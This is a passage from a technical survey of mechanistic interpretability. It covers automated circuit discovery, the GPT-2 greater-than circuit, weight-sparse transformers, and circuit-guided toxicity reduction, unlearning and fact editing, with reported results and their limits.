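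An algorithm can group predictions from a large collection of text that seem to use the same mechanism, without a researcher naming a behaviour first. Michaud and colleagues grouped next-token predictions by the gradient of their loss, which describes how changing the model's weights would improve each prediction. If two gradients point in similar directions, the same change would improve both predictions, which suggests that they depend on the same mechanism. Marks and colleagues extended the approach to sparse features, so that a search can produce a feature circuit for each group.

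Grouping predictions by their gradients or features removes the need to choose a task, but it assumes that similar gradients or features mean similar mechanisms. Two predictions of the same word could have similar gradients because raising that word's score would improve both, even if the model produces them in different ways. The groups also depend on the similarity measure and the number of groups. A group is only a hypothesis, so researchers still have to work out what its members have in common, find a circuit and test it by ablation.

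*Data-driven Circuit Discovery* applies a similar idea to prompts from a dataset that the researcher has already chosen:

1. Use EAP-IG to score every edge for each prompt separately.
2. For each prompt, mark the smallest set of edges that accounts for 99% of the total absolute score.
3. Reduce each prompt's marks to 20 numbers that preserve the main differences between prompts, then group prompts with similar numbers.
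4. Run an ordinary circuit search on each group.

The experimenters compared the groups with random ones to check that splitting the data did not by itself produce any pattern. In all three mixtures of different tasks, every group contained prompts from only one task. In GPT-2 small, the method divided a mixture of IOI and repeated sequences into seven groups. The circuits from the sequence groups were highly faithful on sequences and scored near zero on almost all IOI prompts, while the IOI circuits showed the reverse. Circuits from random groups worked on both tasks.

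The results within single tasks were less clear. The method put the two variants into different groups for all seven pairs in which neither circuit had transferred. In four of these pairs, the resulting circuits clearly worked on different variants, and a fifth showed the same pattern more weakly. Random grouping produced a boundary in two of the seven. For pairs with one-way or two-way transfer, the method did not consistently find more structure than random grouping.

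The experimenters also had to supply the number of variants in these tests, because the automatic rule for choosing the number of groups divided the prompts too finely. That number would not be known for a dataset with unknown mechanisms. The method also needs a correct answer and a corrupted prompt for every example, so the researcher still decides which behaviour to study. Any errors in the EAP-IG scores carry over to the groups. EAP-IG and RelP often identify different components as important, so grouping the same prompts with both methods would be a useful further check.

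## From a subgraph to an explained algorithm and an edited model

A discovered circuit is a list of edges. A researcher can tell from the list that MLP 10 affects the output when GPT-2 small completes "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", but not what information MLP 10 receives or what it does with it. Explaining the algorithm means assigning each node a variable, such as the start year, and each component an operation, such as raising the scores of later years. The researcher then has to test whether the model behaves as this description predicts.

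### Reading the Greater-Than circuit

Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, took these further steps by hand. Their score is the total probability of end years above YY, the last two digits of the start year, minus the total probability of the others. GPT-2 small scores 81.7%. The corrupted prompts change YY to 01, so components that depend on the start year will favour years that are too early.

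Path patching led them to seven attention heads and MLPs 8 to 11. The model still scored 72.7% when only the circuit's paths carried the true start year. When only the rest of the model received it, the score fell to −36.6%. They then worked out what the parts do:

1. Inspect attention. At the last token, the heads attend to YY.
2. Vary the start year and decode each component's output. Multiplying an output by the matrix that produces the logits gives the scores it raises or lowers, a technique known as the logit lens. The heads mainly raise YY itself. MLPs 9 and 10 raise the years above YY, and MLP 11 raises roughly the next 50 years. MLP 8 does not separate later years from earlier ones.
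3. Predict an intervention. If MLP 8 mainly prepares information for the later blocks, corrupting its direct path to the output should do less harm than corrupting its paths through those blocks.
4. Test the prediction. Corrupting the direct path lowered performance by 14%, and corrupting the indirect paths lowered it by 39%. For MLP 10, which seems to write the answer itself, the order was reversed (56% and 16%).

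Neurons in MLP 10 can compute "greater than" together, but no single neuron can do it alone, because a neuron's activation only scales a fixed pattern of score changes. Suppose neuron A's pattern for the years 20, 40 and 60 is (−1, 1, 1) and neuron B's is (0, −1, 1). For a start year of 30, activations of 1 and 0 give (−1, 1, 1), which favours 40 and 60. For a start year of 50, activations of 1 and 2 give (−1, −1, 3), which favours only 60. In GPT-2 small, the ten most important of MLP 10's 3,072 neurons add up to a rough version of the operation.

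Tests gave little support to the idea that the model compares positions on a curve, although the inputs to the MLPs do arrange the start years in order along one. Ablating the dimensions that contain the curve hardly changed performance. Removing all the information about YY that a linear method could extract from the heads' outputs lowered the score only to 64.7%.

New prompts showed where the description "greater-than circuit" does not fit. The year circuit alone recovered 88.9% of performance on price ranges ("ranges from $ 17YY to $ 17"), but only 67.8% on rising number sequences, for which the model also used MLP 7 and two more heads. The model also used the circuit on prompts where it gives wrong answers. After "ended in the year 17YY and started in the year 17", GPT-2 small still predicted a later year, although the start year should be earlier. For "17YY is smaller than 17", where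 the circuit would have helped, the model repeated YY. Hanna, Liu and Variengien could not determine whether the MLPs compare numbers or retrieve a memorised list of later years for each YY.

### Labels and extracted programs

Working out each node's role by hand is slow. With sparse features, researchers can label a node by the texts that activate it or the outputs it promotes, then merge nodes with similar labels, as Marks and colleagues did for their agreement circuit. But even accurate labels cannot explain behaviour that the circuit fails to reproduce. Each label also remains a hypothesis until someone tests it by intervening on the node, as Arora and colleagues did with their groups of neurons.

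Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, automated the whole process for small recurrent networks, which read a list one item at a time and update a hidden state. Their method, MIPS, produces a Python program:

1. Train networks of different sizes and keep the smallest one found that solves the task perfectly.
2. Simplify its weights with transformations that leave its behaviour unchanged.
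3. Group the hidden states into clusters and match the clusters to bits or whole numbers.
4. Tabulate how each state and input determine the next state and the output, then search for the shortest formulas that reproduce the tables.

In step 3, hidden states of 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7 differ by multiples of 1.5, so they can be written as 1.5k + 0.2 with k = 1, 2, 4 and 5. The program can then work with the integer k. A network that adds binary numbers had four clusters, which correspond to two bits: the current output digit and the digit to carry.

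The benchmark included only tasks that the networks had already learned perfectly, and a program counted as a solution only if it was 100% accurate. MIPS solved 32 of the 62 tasks. GPT-4 Turbo, which was given examples of inputs and outputs, solved 30, and it failed 13 of the tasks that MIPS solved.

The program's variables come from the network's hidden states, so the program is better evidence about the mechanism than one fitted only to outputs. But there can be several ways to assign bits to clusters, and MIPS chooses the one that gives the shortest program, which may not be the one the network uses. MIPS also tries every assignment, and the number of assignments grows from 4! = 24 for two bits to 40,320 for three and about 21 trillion for four. A language model's hidden states are unlikely to reduce to a few bits.

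### Weight-sparse transformers

Another approach is to train a model whose circuits are easier to read. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI did this in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025). They trained small transformers on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each neuron therefore has few connections, which makes the model less likely to spread a concept over many neurons.

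Each node is a single neuron or a single channel of an attention head or the residual stream, and each nonzero weight is an edge. For each of 20 tasks with two possible answers, Gao and colleagues trained a mask to find the smallest circuit that reached a fixed loss, replacing every node outside the circuit with its average activation over the training data. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those from ordinary dense models with the same loss on code. Ablating the circuits severely damaged performance on the tasks.

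They then interpreted three circuits by hand, spending about a day on each. The simplest has 12 nodes and 9 edges and determines whether a string should end with a single or a double quotation mark. One neuron in the first MLP block detects either kind of opening mark. A second neuron is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the string.

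The circuit for closing nested lists led to a more demanding test. An attention head averages an "opening bracket" signal over all the preceding tokens, and a second head treats a high average as a sign of nesting. With illustrative numbers, one bracket in 10 tokens gives 0.1 and two give 0.2, so a threshold of 0.15 separates flat lists from nested ones. This algorithm should fail in two ways:

- An unmatched bracket in an earlier code comment should make a flat list look nested.
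- A long nested list should look flat, because two brackets in 40 tokens give only 0.05.

Both failures occurred in the unpruned model, and the second also occurred in dense models of similar ability. These results are better evidence for the explanation than a high faithfulness score, because the explanation predicted mistakes on inputs that were not used to find the circuit.

The third circuit tracks whether a variable is a set or a string. One head copies the variable's name to the place where the code assigns its value, and a later head uses the name to find that place. Gao and colleagues were less certain of this explanation. They had chosen all three tasks because the circuits looked simple.

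The main drawback of sparse models is that they need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, and Gao and colleagues do not expect them to match the most capable models. They therefore also trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with "bridges" that translate activations between the two. Changing the quotation-mark channel in the sparse model and translating the change to the dense model made it much more likely to output the other mark. A second experiment, on predicting a colon or a new line, had a weaker effect. Both experiments used a four-layer dense model.

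*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in these models can be interpreted individually, a far larger fraction than in dense models. It also reports that one weight can contribute to many circuits in different ways, which would complicate removing a behaviour by deleting weights.

### Cutting edges to reduce toxic text

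Ablating a circuit that supports a behaviour can fail to remove that behaviour if the model has another route to it. It can also damage other behaviours that use the same circuit. For example, ablating the year circuit in GPT-2 small should also damage its completion of price ranges. Circuits made of heads and MLP blocks have low task specificity, which suggests that such damage is common.

A faithful circuit may also be the wrong set of edges to remove. If a model has two redundant routes of three edges each, the circuit may contain only one of them, and removing it leaves the other intact. Cutting one edge in each route stops the behaviour with only two ablations. Li, Davies and Nadeau (2023), in *Circuit Breaking*, searched for such a cut directly. They trained a mask over the 11,611 edges of GPT-2 small (counting one input per head) to minimise

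loss on ordinary text − α × loss on toxic text + a penalty for ablating edges.

One mask set 12 edges to zero, and another set 84 edges to their average values. The table compares them with two baselines. Joint fine-tuning trains all the weights on the first two terms of the same objective. Task arithmetic fine-tunes the model towards toxic text and then subtracts the change in weights. An automatic classifier scored toxicity from 0 to 1.

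| Model | Average toxicity of completions | Toxicity on the worst prompts | Loss on ordinary text | Loss on ordinary text after a toxic passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.453 | 0.944 | 4.26 | 4.62 |
| 12 edges ablated | 0.328 | 0.567 | 4.28 | 4.62 |
| 84 edges ablated | 0.280 | 0.441 | 4.18 | 4.52 |
| Task arithmetic | 0.351 | 0.631 | 4.43 | 4.73 |
| Joint fine-tuning | 0.009 | 0.008 | 4.24 | 7.40 |

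The 12 ablations reduced average toxicity by 28% with almost no measured side effects. Fine-tuning nearly eliminated toxic completions but made the model much worse at continuing ordinary text after a toxic passage.

The stated aim was to remove the model's ability to predict toxic text, but neither set of ablations did so. The loss on toxic text rose only from 4.95 to 5.03 with 12 ablations and fell slightly, to 4.90, with 84. The ablations changed the text the model tends to write more than its ability to predict toxic text. The side-effect tests also measure broad averages, so they could miss damage to a rarely used skill.

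### Removing a cue from a classifier

Marks and colleagues used feature circuits for a narrower edit. They trained a classifier on a language model's activations to distinguish professors from nurses, using data in which gender predicted profession perfectly. The labels therefore could not show whether the classifier should use gender or profession. In their method, SHIFT, a person inspects the features in the classifier's circuit and ablates those that seem irrelevant to profession.

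The next table gives accuracies on balanced data. The gender column shows how often the classifier's answer matches the person's gender, so 50% is ideal. The worst group is whichever of the four combinations of gender and profession has the lowest accuracy.

| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| CBP, a competing method | 83.3% | 60.1% | 67.7% |
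| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT, then retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |

Accuracy on profession rose as the influence of gender fell, so the edit did little harm to the intended skill. An equivalent edit to neurons reached only 75.5% on profession and 41.5% for the worst group, which suggests that the choice of units matters. SHIFT depends on a person recognising the unwanted features. Its goal is also easier than unlearning, because it only has to stop one classifier from using gender, not erase the language model's representation of gender.

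### Whether forgetting lasts

To remove a fact, an edit has to work for every way of asking about it. In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) tested whether choosing the right components to edit helps. Using facts about which sport an athlete plays, they fine-tuned only selected components of Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B and compared several ways of selecting them.

Attribution patching and causal tracing (a form of activation patching) choose components by their effect on the output. Another approach is to find the MLP blocks that look up the fact. To do this, Guo and colleagues trained simple classifiers to predict the sport from each layer's activations and selected the early layers where accuracy rose quickly. The table shows results after unlearning the sport of every basketball player. The first two columns give the share of questions about these players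 that the model still answered correctly, and MMLU is a broad test of knowledge.

| Components trained | Original question format | Multiple choice | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen by attribution patching | 0.0% | 76.7% | 60.2% |
| Chosen by causal tracing | 20.1% | 84.9% | 61.1% |
| Fact-lookup MLP blocks | 0.2% | 11.0% | 61.3% |
| All MLP blocks | 0.0% | 27.9% | 60.6% |
| Whole model | 0.0% | 19.6% | 59.5% |
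| Random components | 95.2% | 82.2% | 61.2% |

The edit guided by attribution patching appeared perfect in the original question format, but the model still gave the "forgotten" answer 77% of the time in multiple-choice form. Attribution patching had favoured later MLP blocks, which turn a retrieved fact into an answer. Training those blocks can suppress the answer in one format while leaving the fact available in others.

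Guo and colleagues also tested whether forgotten facts would return. They edited the model to give the wrong sports for 16 or 64 athletes, retrained it on the true sports of half of them, and tested it on the other half. Models edited with causal tracing recovered up to 63% of the forgotten information, compared with about 20% for fact-lookup edits. But editing the whole model, all the MLP blocks or even random components gave results comparable to those of the fact-lookup edits. On a second dataset of varied facts, no edited model relearned more than 7%, so the results did not distinguish the methods.

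Localisation therefore helped when it identified where the model retrieves the fact, but could be worse than no localisation when it relied on output effects alone. The successful version required knowing what the components do, which the researchers worked out by hand.

### Editing facts along a circuit

Replacing a fact also requires the model to use the new version in further reasoning. For example, if an edit changes a person's citizenship, the model should also change its answer about the head of state of that person's country. *Addressing the Reasoning Gap* (Zhao, He and colleagues, April 2026) introduced MCircKE, which uses a circuit to determine where to make such edits.

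For each edit, they write a question that chains the facts together, such as one about the head of state of Fernando Santos's country, and a corrupted version about Lionel Messi. They use EAP-IG to find the circuit of most important edges. They then train small additions to the weight matrices in that circuit, a technique called low-rank adaptation (LoRA), and leave all other weights unchanged. The table shows accuracy on 3,000 edits to GPT-2 Large.

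| Method | Multi-step questions | Direct questions |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA without a circuit | 24.1% | 48.9% |
| ROME, which edits a chosen MLP layer | 15.0% | 53.0% |
| CaKE, which trains on extra multi-step examples | 35.0% | 71.7% |
| MCircKE | 50.4% | 64.9% |

MCircKE scored highest on multi-step questions but below CaKE on direct ones. In the larger GPT-J, its lead over CaKE on multi-step questions was only three points (59.3% to 56.3%). Its measured side effects were small. Scores changed by 0.10% on MMLU and 0.24% on a common-sense test, compared with 0.34% and 1.24% for LoRA without a circuit.

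A control experiment on 1,000 GPT-2 Large edits supports the choice of circuit. Training the circuit gave 67.7% on multi-step questions, compared with 39.3% for training the full graph and 15.1% for training the same number of random edges. However, part of the gain may come from the chain of facts behind the multi-step question, which the search uses but ordinary LoRA does not receive.

These results show that a circuit can be a good place to train a new fact, but the circuit may not be specific to that fact. Zhao and colleagues found that circuits for different facts overlapped much more than random sets of components. They see this as a chance to reuse circuits and save computation, but it also means that an edit to one fact changes components that other facts rely on. Broad tests such as MMLU would probably not detect damage to a few related facts. The experiments covered only one edit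 at a time, so we don't know how many edits the shared components can hold before the edits interfere with each other.
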